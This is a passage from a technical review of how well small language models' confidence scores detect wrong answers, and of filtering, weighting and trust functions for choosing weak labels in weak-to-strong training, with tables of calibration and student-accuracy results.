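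On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points and its predictions by about 22. The hard-easy effect was much milder than a fixed level of confidence would produce, so a small model can sometimes detect that a set of tasks is harder. Tmax-9B's predictions were still far too high on both benchmarks.

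Average predictions don't show whether a model is less confident on the tasks it fails. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success and failed all 32 times. On another, it predicted 18% and succeeded once. Suvarna and colleagues don't report AUROC, but the Brier scores on TBLite (lower is better) aren't encouraging: 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. The scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24 if each model had predicted its own average success rate for every task.

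A second experiment is closer to labelling, because the models judged finished work. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task, and each model scored the attempts from their logs. On TBLite, picking an attempt at random gave a success 42% of the time. Picking the one Qwen3.5-9B scored highest raised this to 54%, compared with 65% for GLM-5.2's choice and 85% for a perfect judge. The small model's scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking its own attempts, but the scores themselves could be badly wrong. On a Terminal-Bench task where only one of the 32 attempts succeeded, it scored 31 as successes.

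With one frontier model and two closely related small ones, the study can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Stated confidence may be a poor choice of score. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) compared it with two alternatives in three models of 7B or 8B parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, without looking anything up.

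One alternative was agreement. The model answered each question ten more times with some randomness, and a second model grouped the answers by meaning. The score was the share of the ten that matched the original answer. The other used the probabilities of the first word or piece of a word in the answer. If $p_1,\dots,p_{100}$ are the 100 highest probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, the score is

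$$\phi = 1 + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i}{\log 100}.$$

It is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly over all 100. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Agreement | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
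| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |

Stated confidence was clearly worst on PopQA. On TriviaQA, it did worse than the other methods for two models and matched the first-token score for Qwen2.5-7B. The first-token score did about as well as agreement or better throughout, and it doesn't require generating ten extra answers.

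The difference between the first-token score and stated confidence matters most when few answers are right. On PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B had 190 right answers and 810 wrong ones. If each score follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong answers, a first-token threshold that keeps half of the right answers would also keep about 31 wrong ones, so 75% of the kept answers would be right. With stated confidence, the threshold would keep about 110 wrong answers, and only 46% of the kept answers would be right.

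The token score ranked errors better on PopQA, the harder dataset. This result is compatible with confidence failing on hard inputs, because a dataset with low average accuracy can still mix questions the model answers reliably with questions it doesn't. As with the pooled AUROC for easy and hard inputs, a score can do well by separating these two groups, even if it doesn't rank correct answers above wrong ones when the questions are equally difficult. Gabriel and Wang also don't expect their score to catch errors where the model puts high probability on a wrong answer.

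Below 7B the evidence is thinner:

- For Gemma 3 4B, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, where nearly 98% of the scores were at the top of the scale. A score based on token probabilities reached 0.701.
- *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two 3B models on TriviaQA. A token-probability score had an AUROC of 0.718 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.887 for Qwen2.5-3B, and a measure of disagreement between sampled answers had 0.691 and 0.892. But the models got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right, so the figures are very uncertain.
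- For Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between five samples reached 0.823 on 200 problems in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and found that confidence scores from the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, were often close to random guessing. They averaged their token score over the model's whole response, which included a short written explanation, so the score may have diluted the uncertainty about the answer itself.

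More accurate models tend to have more informative token probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, using the probability of the chosen letter as the confidence score. AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy. Among models between 6B and 8B, average AUROC ranged from 0.518 for Falcon 7B (29% accuracy) to 0.712 for Llama 3 8B (59% accuracy). Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a supervisor's scores are useful.

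AUROC also varied with the kind of question. Averaged over all 14 models, it was 0.719 on ARC-Challenge and 0.666 on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 24 points lower. AUROC was lowest, at 0.579, on WinoGrande, which tests what ambiguous pronouns refer to, even though the models were more accurate there than on TruthfulQA. Plaut and colleagues suggest that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models.

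Token probabilities can be poorly calibrated even when they rank answers better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.783 for Gemma-3-4B's stated confidence and 0.497 for its token probabilities, on questions it answered with only 16% accuracy. Using P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, can lower ECE. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), it cut the ECE of Phi-2, a 2.7B model, on ARC-Challenge from 0.134 to 0.080 or less, depending on the prompt. For an 8B DeepSeek model, ECE remained high, falling from 0.383 to between 0.320 and 0.339.

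Stated confidence sometimes outperforms token probabilities. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), its AUROC was about 3.8 points higher (on a scale of 0 to 100). Five values accounted for 92% of the stated scores, so many answers were tied. Using the probabilities of the digits in the stated number, instead of just the digits the model wrote, removed most of the ties but raised AUROC by only another 0.9 points. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several earlier studies with conflicting results on which score is better, and finds that the result can depend on the method of comparison even when the answers are the same.

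For small models, I would still expect token probabilities to be the safer default.

Most of the direct comparisons in models under 10B parameters favour scores based on token probabilities over stated confidence. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a test of eight scores for deciding when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. Scores based on token probabilities beat stated confidence in that test too.

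Agreement can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In the Gemma 3 4B study, all ten sampled answers were wrong on 36% of 2,000 questions. If those wrong answers match, they get a high agreement score. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this kind of failure on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Agreement was worst at ranking errors for GPT-4.1, whose answers agreed most. GPT-4.1 is not a small model, so this result only suggests what may happen when a small supervisor has a consistent misconception.

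### Instruction tuning and the chat format

Most of these models are *instruction-tuned*, meaning developers trained them further to follow requests and hold conversations. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effect of this training from that of the *chat template*, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. They tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, before instruction tuning, after it without the template, and after it with the template.

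Their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, not just the chosen one, so it isn't comparable with Shen's.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
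| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, instruction tuning added 13.1 percentage points to expected calibration error (ECE) and the template added another 2.7, while accuracy rose slightly. Before tuning, the smaller model in each family was calibrated about as well as the larger one, or better. Tuning and the template together raised the smaller model's ECE by about twice as much as the larger model's, or more. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the poor calibration of small chat models.

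This matters mainly to developers who use a ready-made chat model as the supervisor. Afzali and colleagues instead trained OPT-125M, a plain language model, directly on preference labels, so its scores come from a different kind of training.

Tao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about tuning, finding that instruction-tuned models in the Qwen3 family had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the originals at every size. The two teams measured different things. Tao and colleagues had each model write a short explanation first and scored only the answer it gave, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read the probabilities of the four letters directly. A developer can't assume that tuning has the same effect on every score.

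Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when the chat template marked it as their own. They inserted each of the four options in turn, either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Confidence was 16 points higher for the model's supposed reply when measured with P(True), 18 points higher with a stated percentage and 27 points higher with verbal ratings such as "high". Many of these replies were options the model wouldn't have chosen, so the format alone was enough to raise its confidence.

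One study improves calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. Compared with the usual format, this lowered ECE on MMLU by an average of 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with verbal ratings. The Brier score also improved, but the study doesn't report AUROC. If the change lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, a developer would get more realistic scores but still not know which labels to drop.

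## Filtering and weighting weak labels by confidence

Even small models often give correct labels somewhat higher confidence scores than wrong ones, so dropping low-scoring labels should leave a cleaner training set. In several experiments, this produced a better student. But a filter can also raise the share of correct labels just by discarding hard inputs, and a better student doesn't show whether the filter detected wrong labels or only removed hard inputs.

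### The two procedures

Confidence filtering trains the student only on the labels that score above a threshold, or on a fixed share of them, such as the 30% with the highest scores. Weighting keeps every label, but each example's loss $\ell_i$ counts in proportion to a weight $w_i$ that rises with the score:

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i.$$

Filtering is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1.

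Suppose half of the labels have a calibrated score of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, so 25% of all labels are wrong. Keeping only the upper half cuts this to 10% but throws away half of the data. The weight $C$ from the first section, which is $2(p-0.5)$ for a score $p$, is 0.8 for the upper half and 0.2 for the lower. Wrong labels then carry 16% of the total weight:

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.4}{0.8+0.2}=0.16.$$

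A filter that keeps a fixed share of labels depends only on how the scores rank, but weighting also depends on their values. If an overconfident supervisor gave scores of 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.6, the top half would contain the same labels, but the weights would be 0.98 and 0.90. Wrong labels would then carry 24% of the total weight, almost as much as with no weighting. Rescaling the scores can therefore make weighting much more useful even when it doesn't change which labels the filter keeps.

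### Preference labels from very small supervisors

The most favourable results come from Afzali and colleagues, who use OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B as supervisors. Each supervisor learns to score replies by minimizing $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$ on pairs labelled by a person, where $s^+$ is the score of the preferred reply and $s^-$ the score of the other. The main dataset is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which has one part on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. On new pairs from this dataset, the supervisors agreed with the human label 63% to 69% of the time, so by that standard about a third of the weak labels are wrong.

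The students learn from these labels through *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by $C$:

$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[C\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this training, $x$ is the prompt, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected replies. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the student may move from the copy.

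The table gives the share of test prompts on which a *reward model*, a separate model that scores replies, rated the student's reply above one from the student before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. The first human column comes from the same comparison as the filtering results. The last column is for students trained on human labels for the whole dataset, including the 30% used to train the supervisors.

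| Student | Data | All weak labels | Top 30% | Weighted | Human labels | Human labels, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 67.4% | 72.3% | 72.9% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 66.8% | 70.1% | 72.7% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 65.9% | 67.7% | 69.9% | 64.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 66.9% | 70.6% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 52.3% | 58.7% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 58.5% |
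| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 63.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |

In every row, training on the 30% of weak labels with the highest confidence beat training on all of them, by 4.7 points on average. Weighting did even better on average, although about half of its lead over filtering comes from one row, Qwen on helpful replies.

The comparison with human labels is less clear. Afzali and colleagues report that the most confident weak labels work substantially better than the full set of human labels. The last column of the table supports this only for harmless replies. The two perform about equally on helpful replies, and human labels do better on the combined data. The paper also gives a second set of human-label figures for the combined data, 71.5% for OPT and 71.1% for Qwen, but doesn't explain why they differ from the 64.4% and 61.8% in the table. Compared with these higher figures, the filtered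 weak labels do worse for OPT and about the same for Qwen.

Weighting has broader support. Across students of 13 or 14 billion parameters, three datasets and three training objectives, weighting beat human labels in 17 of 18 comparisons, by about 3 points on average. It also did better on average when GPT-4 was used as an alternative judge. However, each result comes from a single training run. When Afzali and colleagues scored the same students on three separate parts of the test set, the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 5 points. Their claim that weighting needs only 20% of the human labels to match the full set is based on a difference of 0.6 points.

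### Whether the filter found wrong labels

Reward-model scores are a poor guide to how many training labels were right. Afzali and colleagues test a baseline that labels data using the probabilities a small model assigns to each whole reply. On the combined data, Qwen2.5-0.5B's labels from this method agreed with human labels only 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet a 14B student trained on them scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% for one trained on human labels and 80.6% for one trained with confidence weighting. Perhaps the near-random labels had a consistent bias, such as toward a certain style, that also raised reward-model scores.

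A more direct test would compare how often the supervisors agree with people on the top 30% of pairs and on the rest, but the paper reports only overall agreement. Another useful control would be a student trained on *human* labels for the same top 30%. If that student did equally well, the score would indicate which pairs are informative rather than which labels are correct.

The human labels are noisy too, so some disagreements aren't the supervisor's mistakes. In one pair that Afzali and colleagues print, both replies read "You're welcome," so the human label is arbitrary, and the supervisor's weight was appropriately low, at 0.03. But in another pair, neither reply addresses a question about avoiding taxes, and the weight was 0.9999. In UltraFeedback, one of the other datasets, the "human" labels come from GPT-4.

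The supervisors also had an easier task because the pairs they labelled were a random sample from the same dataset as their training pairs, so there was no distribution shift. Afzali and colleagues tried a harder arrangement in which the supervisor judged new replies that the student wrote during training. On HH-RLHF the student scored 55.1% with weighting and 56.3% with the coin-toss baseline, and on Reddit summaries it scored 46.2% and 44.1%. A ready-made reward model, also with half a billion parameters, reached 85.3% and 66.9% in the same role. The small supervisor's labels were poor on the unfamiliar replies, and weighting them by confidence helped little.

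Weighting also did not fully protect against consistent errors in the gold labels. Afzali and colleagues added harmful examples with flipped labels to the supervisor's training data. As the share of these examples rose from 5% to 20%, the weighted student's score on harmless replies fell from 69.3% to 65.1%. The baseline's score fell further, from 70.1% to 62.2%. Weighting may have limited the damage, but the two also used different labelling methods.

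### Filtering by agreement

On tasks with known answers, researchers can check the weak labels directly. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, proposed an early filter of this kind. They ask the supervisor each question several times, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions and rewording maths problems with GPT-4o. If $p_k$ is the share of replies that give answer $k$, the uncertainty is the entropy

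$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Five replies of 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5% have an entropy of 1.05, and five identical replies have an entropy of 0. The student trains only on the half of the questions whose replies have the lowest entropy.

Their weighting method keeps every reply and gives answer $k$ the weight $e^{p_k/T}/\sum_j e^{p_j/T}$, with $T=0.2$. In the example, the replies of 5% and 10% each get a weight of 0.42, and the single reply of 2% gets 0.16. If all five replies agree, each gets a weight of 1.

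Guo and Yang found that, on all four datasets, weak labels became steadily less accurate as entropy rose. The table shows the effect of filtering with Llama2-7B as the supervisor and Llama3-8B as the student. The method produces extra training examples by asking each question several times, so one column shows results for a student limited to the original number.

| Dataset | Supervisor | Student, no filter | Filtered, same amount of data | Filtered, all replies | Student with gold labels |
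|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 80.1% | 78.6% | 84.1% | 86.1% | 89.1% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 40.4% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 60.9% |
| ETHICS, moral judgements | 79.0% | 60.5% | 80.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 5.8% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 12.6% |

Across four pairs of models and four datasets, filtering with all replies raised the student's accuracy in 14 of 16 cases. Weighting also helped in 14. Filtering clearly hurt once, when Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.9% to 45.8%. The largest gains were on ETHICS, where the unfiltered student had done much worse than its supervisor.

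Some of the gain may come from changes to the training questions rather than from the use of uncertainty. The filtered students were trained on questions with shuffled options or new wording, which can itself make a model less sensitive to option order, while the unfiltered students were trained only on the original questions. Training a student on the altered questions without a filter would have separated the two effects.

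### Bringing hard questions back

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, sampled ten worked solutions to each maths problem, took the most common answer as the weak label and used its share of the ten as the confidence score. Raising the confidence threshold consistently made the retained labels more accurate. The student's accuracy also rose at first, but fell once the threshold was too strict.

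They trace the fall to the questions that the filter removed. Raising the threshold gave the student cleaner labels but fewer examples of the problems it most needed to learn. The competition problems in MATH are rated for difficulty from 1 to 5, and the average rating of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 as the threshold rose. Counting and probability problems shrank from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%.

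Shi and colleagues therefore add a second stage:

1. Train the student on the weak labels that pass the filter.
2. Have this student answer the discarded questions ten times each.
3. Keep the answers on which it agrees with itself often enough, and add them to the first set.
4. Train a fresh copy of the original student on both sets.

The table gives the student's accuracy. In each pair, a chat model of 7 or 8 billion parameters supervised a student of 67 or 70 billion.

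| Models | Test | No filter | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GSM8K | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 | MATH | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek | GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek | MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the gain came from the first filter, and the second stage added between about half a point and two points. With a first-stage threshold of 60%, the Llama student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.1% to 81.5% when the second stage brought back only answers that passed the second filter, but fell to 78.8% when it brought back all of them.

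The Llama student closed 120% of the gap on GSM8K by Burns and colleagues' measure, which means it did better than a student trained on gold labels. But the figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points, so small changes in accuracy produce large changes in the percentage. These results also use the best thresholds, which varied between tasks, and a developer without gold labels wouldn't know which to choose.

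### Two filters that look equally successful

Label accuracy rises at stricter thresholds, which may be because the filter identifies wrong labels among questions of similar difficulty or just because it drops hard questions, where wrong labels are common.

Suppose a supervisor mislabels 5% of 800 easy inputs and 50% of 200 hard ones. A developer tries two filters that each keep 720 easy labels and 70 hard ones.

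| | No filter | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy labels kept | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong among them | 40 (5%) | 36 (5%) | 36 (5%) |
| Hard labels kept | 200 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong among them | 100 (50%) | 10 (14%) | 35 (50%) |
| Error rate, all kept labels | 14% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Error rate at the original mix of inputs | 14% | 6.9% | 14% |

Both filters cut the overall error rate substantially, but half of the labels the second filter keeps on hard inputs are still wrong. Within the easy and hard groups, it does no better than chance at removing errors, so the developer could get the same result by keeping a random 90% of the easy labels and a random 35% of the hard ones. The second filter lowers the overall error rate only because it reduces hard inputs from 20% of the data to 9%. Similarly, a pooled AUROC can look good when the score only separates easy inputs from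 hard ones.

The last row corrects for this by applying each filter's error rates to the original 80:20 mix. This gives $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times14.3\%=6.9\%$ for the first filter and the original 14% for the second.

The first filter keeps only 60 of the 100 correct labels on hard inputs, and the second keeps only 35. A student that needs hard examples may do worse with either filter than the cleaner labels would suggest, as Shi and colleagues' students did at strict thresholds.

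To show that confidence identifies wrong labels, a study has to report the error rate and coverage of the kept labels within groups of similar difficulty, and define those groups without using the supervisor's mistakes. To show that identifying wrong labels helped the student, it should train a second student after dropping the same number of labels from each group at random, and test both students on hard inputs. The random filter is an important control because it leaves the same mix of easy and hard inputs.

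None of the three filtering experiments compares the accuracy of kept labels across levels of difficulty. Guo and Yang plot label accuracy against entropy for each dataset as a whole. Shi and colleagues come closest. They measure both label accuracy and difficulty at each threshold, but they don't break accuracy down by difficulty. The preference data used by Afzali and colleagues have no difficulty ratings, though the error rates of other small models could serve as ratings. Trust functions, another way to choose which weak labels to keep, outperform confidence selection in most comparisons, and the next section describes them.

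### Does the student inherit bad calibration?

A student trained on weak labels may later label data itself, as in the second stage above, so its own confidence scores matter too. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound that ties the student's calibration error to the supervisor's. They use the *marginal calibration error* (MCE), which compares the predicted probability of each class with how often that class is correct at that probability, and adds up the average gaps. For two classes it is twice the ECE. Their bound is

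$$\bigl|\text{MCE}_{\text{student}}-\text{MCE}_{\text{supervisor}}\bigr|\le 2\sqrt{1-e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the supervisor's. It is the average over inputs of $\sum_k q_k\log(q_k/r_k)$, with $q_k$ the supervisor's probability for class $k$ and $r_k$ the student's.

As $d$ shrinks, the two calibration errors must converge, so a student that closely matches a badly calibrated supervisor will also be badly calibrated. The bound is loose at realistic distances. If the supervisor always assigns its label a probability of 0.9 and the student assigns the same label 0.8, then $d$ is 0.037 and the bound allows their ECEs to differ by 0.19, although the scores differ by only 0.10.

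The bound also needs a condition that the theorem doesn't state. Suppose two classes are equally common and the supervisor gives each class 0.5 on every input, so it is perfectly calibrated. The student always gives 0.51 to the correct class. The two models' probabilities are almost identical ($d=0.0002$), so the bound limits the student's MCE to 0.03. But the student is always right at a confidence of 0.51, and its MCE is 0.98. The bound does hold if inputs that get the same score from the supervisor also get the same score as each other from the student, and vice versa. Both models then group the inputs in the same way, so the accuracy in each group stays the same and the calibration error can change only as much as the scores do.

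Yao and colleagues tested small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on pairs of harmless and harmful replies. Larger students tended to have higher ECE, and for a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor got larger. Yao and colleagues suggest that a larger supervisor may be less well calibrated, while a smaller one may differ more from its student. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't test the bound closely.

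Even when the bound holds, it covers only the average over all inputs. A student that exactly copied the labels and scores of the supervisor from the second section would look perfectly calibrated on average but be as overconfident as that supervisor on hard inputs.

### Which errors the student inherits

Purity counts all wrong labels equally, but a student won't learn all of them equally well. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out for a simple case where the labels are numbers, the loss is squared error and the student is linear. Such a student can represent only certain patterns in the data. Split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't. In the basic case, where the student learns the closest pattern it can represent, the mean squared errors are

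$$\text{supervisor}=\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2+\lVert e_{\text{out}}\rVert^2,\qquad \text{student}=A+\lVert e_{\text{in}}\rVert^2.$$

$A$ is the error the student would make even with gold labels. The second part of the supervisor's error disappears because the student cannot reproduce it.

Suppose a supervisor's mean squared error of 5 is the sum of two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and a student has $A=2$. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 6, worse than the supervisor's. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, in which equally accurate supervisors produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

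A filter could therefore raise purity without helping the student, by removing errors the student would have ignored. The dangerous errors follow a pattern the student can learn, such as labelling every review that contains "unpredictable" as positive. A more capable student has a lower $A$ but can represent more of these patterns, so it may copy more of its supervisor's mistakes.

Li and Cai study how to choose and combine whole supervisors rather than how to weight individual labels by confidence. Their experiments are all synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. How often real supervisors' errors have such structure is an open question.

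They also prove that unlabeled data isn't always enough to determine which supervisor to trust. They construct two situations with the same inputs and the same predictions from two supervisors. The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. Distinguishing the two requires gold labels or knowledge of how the supervisors' training turned the truth into their predictions. Gold labels drawn at random can still miss the inputs that matter. If a kind of input makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 random gold labels include none of it.

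## Other signals for finding wrong labels

A confidence score depends only on the supervisor's outputs. A developer can also examine the supervisor's internal activations, compare its labels with other models' answers, or use the strong student's existing knowledge. These signals may reveal errors that confidence scores don't, but each has its own failure modes.

### The supervisor's internal state

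Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers from which it calculates the probabilities of the possible tokens. The hidden state may contain evidence about whether an answer is right that the probabilities don't reflect. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use this evidence to choose weak labels:

1. The supervisor labels a dataset that already has gold labels. For each answer, the researchers save the hidden state from the last layer at the final token.
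2. A small network, the *trust function*, learns to predict from the hidden state whether the label is right.
3. The supervisor labels a new dataset without gold labels, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

The trust function takes little extra computation because the supervisor has to process every example anyway. Its main drawback is that it needs gold labels for training. In a test on chess puzzles, its error-detection AUROC was 0.76 after training on 100 gold labels, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000. The developer also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which are usually unavailable for commercial models.

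An atypicality score depends only on the input, but a trust function can also use the answer. On the chess puzzles, the hidden state at the end of the question gave an AUROC of 0.74, and the hidden state at the end of the answer gave 0.96. The trust function therefore seems to do more than recognize difficult questions.

The table shows how well trust functions worked on new data.

| Supervisor | Gold labels from | Applied to | AUROC | Purity of kept labels |
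|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | 0.998 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | ARC-Easy | 0.997 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | OpenBookQA, science | 1.000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | SciQ, science | 0.851 | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MMLU | SocialIQA, social situations | 0.761 | 90.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | Omni-MATH, olympiad problems | 0.830 | 68.5% |
| Gemma3-1B | GSM8K | MATH | 0.841 | 95.4% |
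| Qwen3-0.6B | Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | 0.914 | 95.3% |

Purity can be high despite a moderate AUROC because the filter keeps only the top-ranked labels, at most 2,000 for each of the five question-answering datasets.

The near-perfect results on ARC and OpenBookQA are suspicious. Qwen3-0.6B answers only 39% of OpenBookQA's test questions correctly, so it would be remarkable if its hidden state revealed nearly all its mistakes. A likelier explanation is that the trust function was trained on the test questions. Its training set had about 100,000 MMLU questions, but the exam has only about 16,000. The larger training collection usually distributed with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report checking for overlap. They also found that trust functions trained on MMLU had a higher average AUROC across the five datasets (0.92) than ones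 trained on each dataset's own questions (0.82). They attribute this to MMLU's size, but overlap would also explain it.

### Trust scores against confidence

Uzunoğlu and colleagues compared trust functions with several other ways of choosing the same number of labels. These included the supervisor's average log-probability per token and the same score with five solved examples added to the prompt. The table gives the students' average accuracy on the question-answering datasets across eight supervisor-student pairs. It separates the datasets that may overlap with the trust function's training data from the other two.

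| Training labels | ARC and OpenBookQA | SciQ and SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random weak labels | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Highest confidence | 70.7% | 73.8% |
| Highest confidence, five examples in prompt | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Highest trust | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Gold labels | 73.8% | 74.9% |

Plain confidence was hardly better than choosing at random. Trust functions did about as well as gold labels, but on SciQ and SocialIQA they beat five-example confidence by only 0.2 points. A developer who can write five good examples might get most of the benefit without training a trust function.

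Trust functions had a clearer advantage in one of the maths experiments. Llama-3.1-8B started at 45.8% on problems from MATH. Training on random labels from Gemma3-1B lowered this to 43.0%, and training on Gemma's most confident labels lowered it to 41.3%. Training on the most trusted labels raised accuracy to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% from gold labels. The differences were smaller when Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B and the test was AIME, a school mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B scored 26.0% with random labels, 25.6% with confident ones and 26.6% with trusted ones.

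On chess, seven of eight students solved more test puzzles after training on trusted labels than after training on confident ones. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which solved 35.4% with trusted labels and 36.9% with confident ones.

### Easier puzzles or better labels?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the trust function on chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor. Every puzzle in the dataset has a difficulty rating, and the trust function selected easier puzzles than either random selection or confidence did. To measure how much the easier puzzles helped, they built a control set by choosing puzzles at random within each band of ratings, in the same proportions as the trusted set. The filtering experiments in the previous section lacked this control.

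| Student | Random | Random, same difficulty as trusted set | Trusted | Trusted puzzles with gold labels | Random puzzles with gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% | 36.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 39.9% |

Easier puzzles account for most of the gain from the trust function for the smallest student, about a third for the 4B student, and none for the two largest students. The trust function therefore probably found right labels among puzzles with similar ratings. These results are better evidence of that than a rise in overall purity, but they aren't conclusive, because a puzzle's rating may not match how hard it is for a small language model. Within a band of ratings, the trust function could still have chosen the puzzles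 that were easiest for the supervisor. Purity in each band would help settle this, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

The gold-label columns help separate the effect of puzzle choice from the effect of label quality. With gold labels, the 14B student did 3.7 points better on the trusted puzzles than on random ones, and the 1.7B student did 1.8 points better. The other two did slightly worse on the trusted puzzles. Replacing the trusted set's weak labels with gold ones didn't help any student. Only 4.7% of these weak labels were wrong by the dataset's standard, and some of those were good moves that the dataset didn't list. According to Uzunoğlu and colleagues, 66% of the moves in such cases lead to checkmate.

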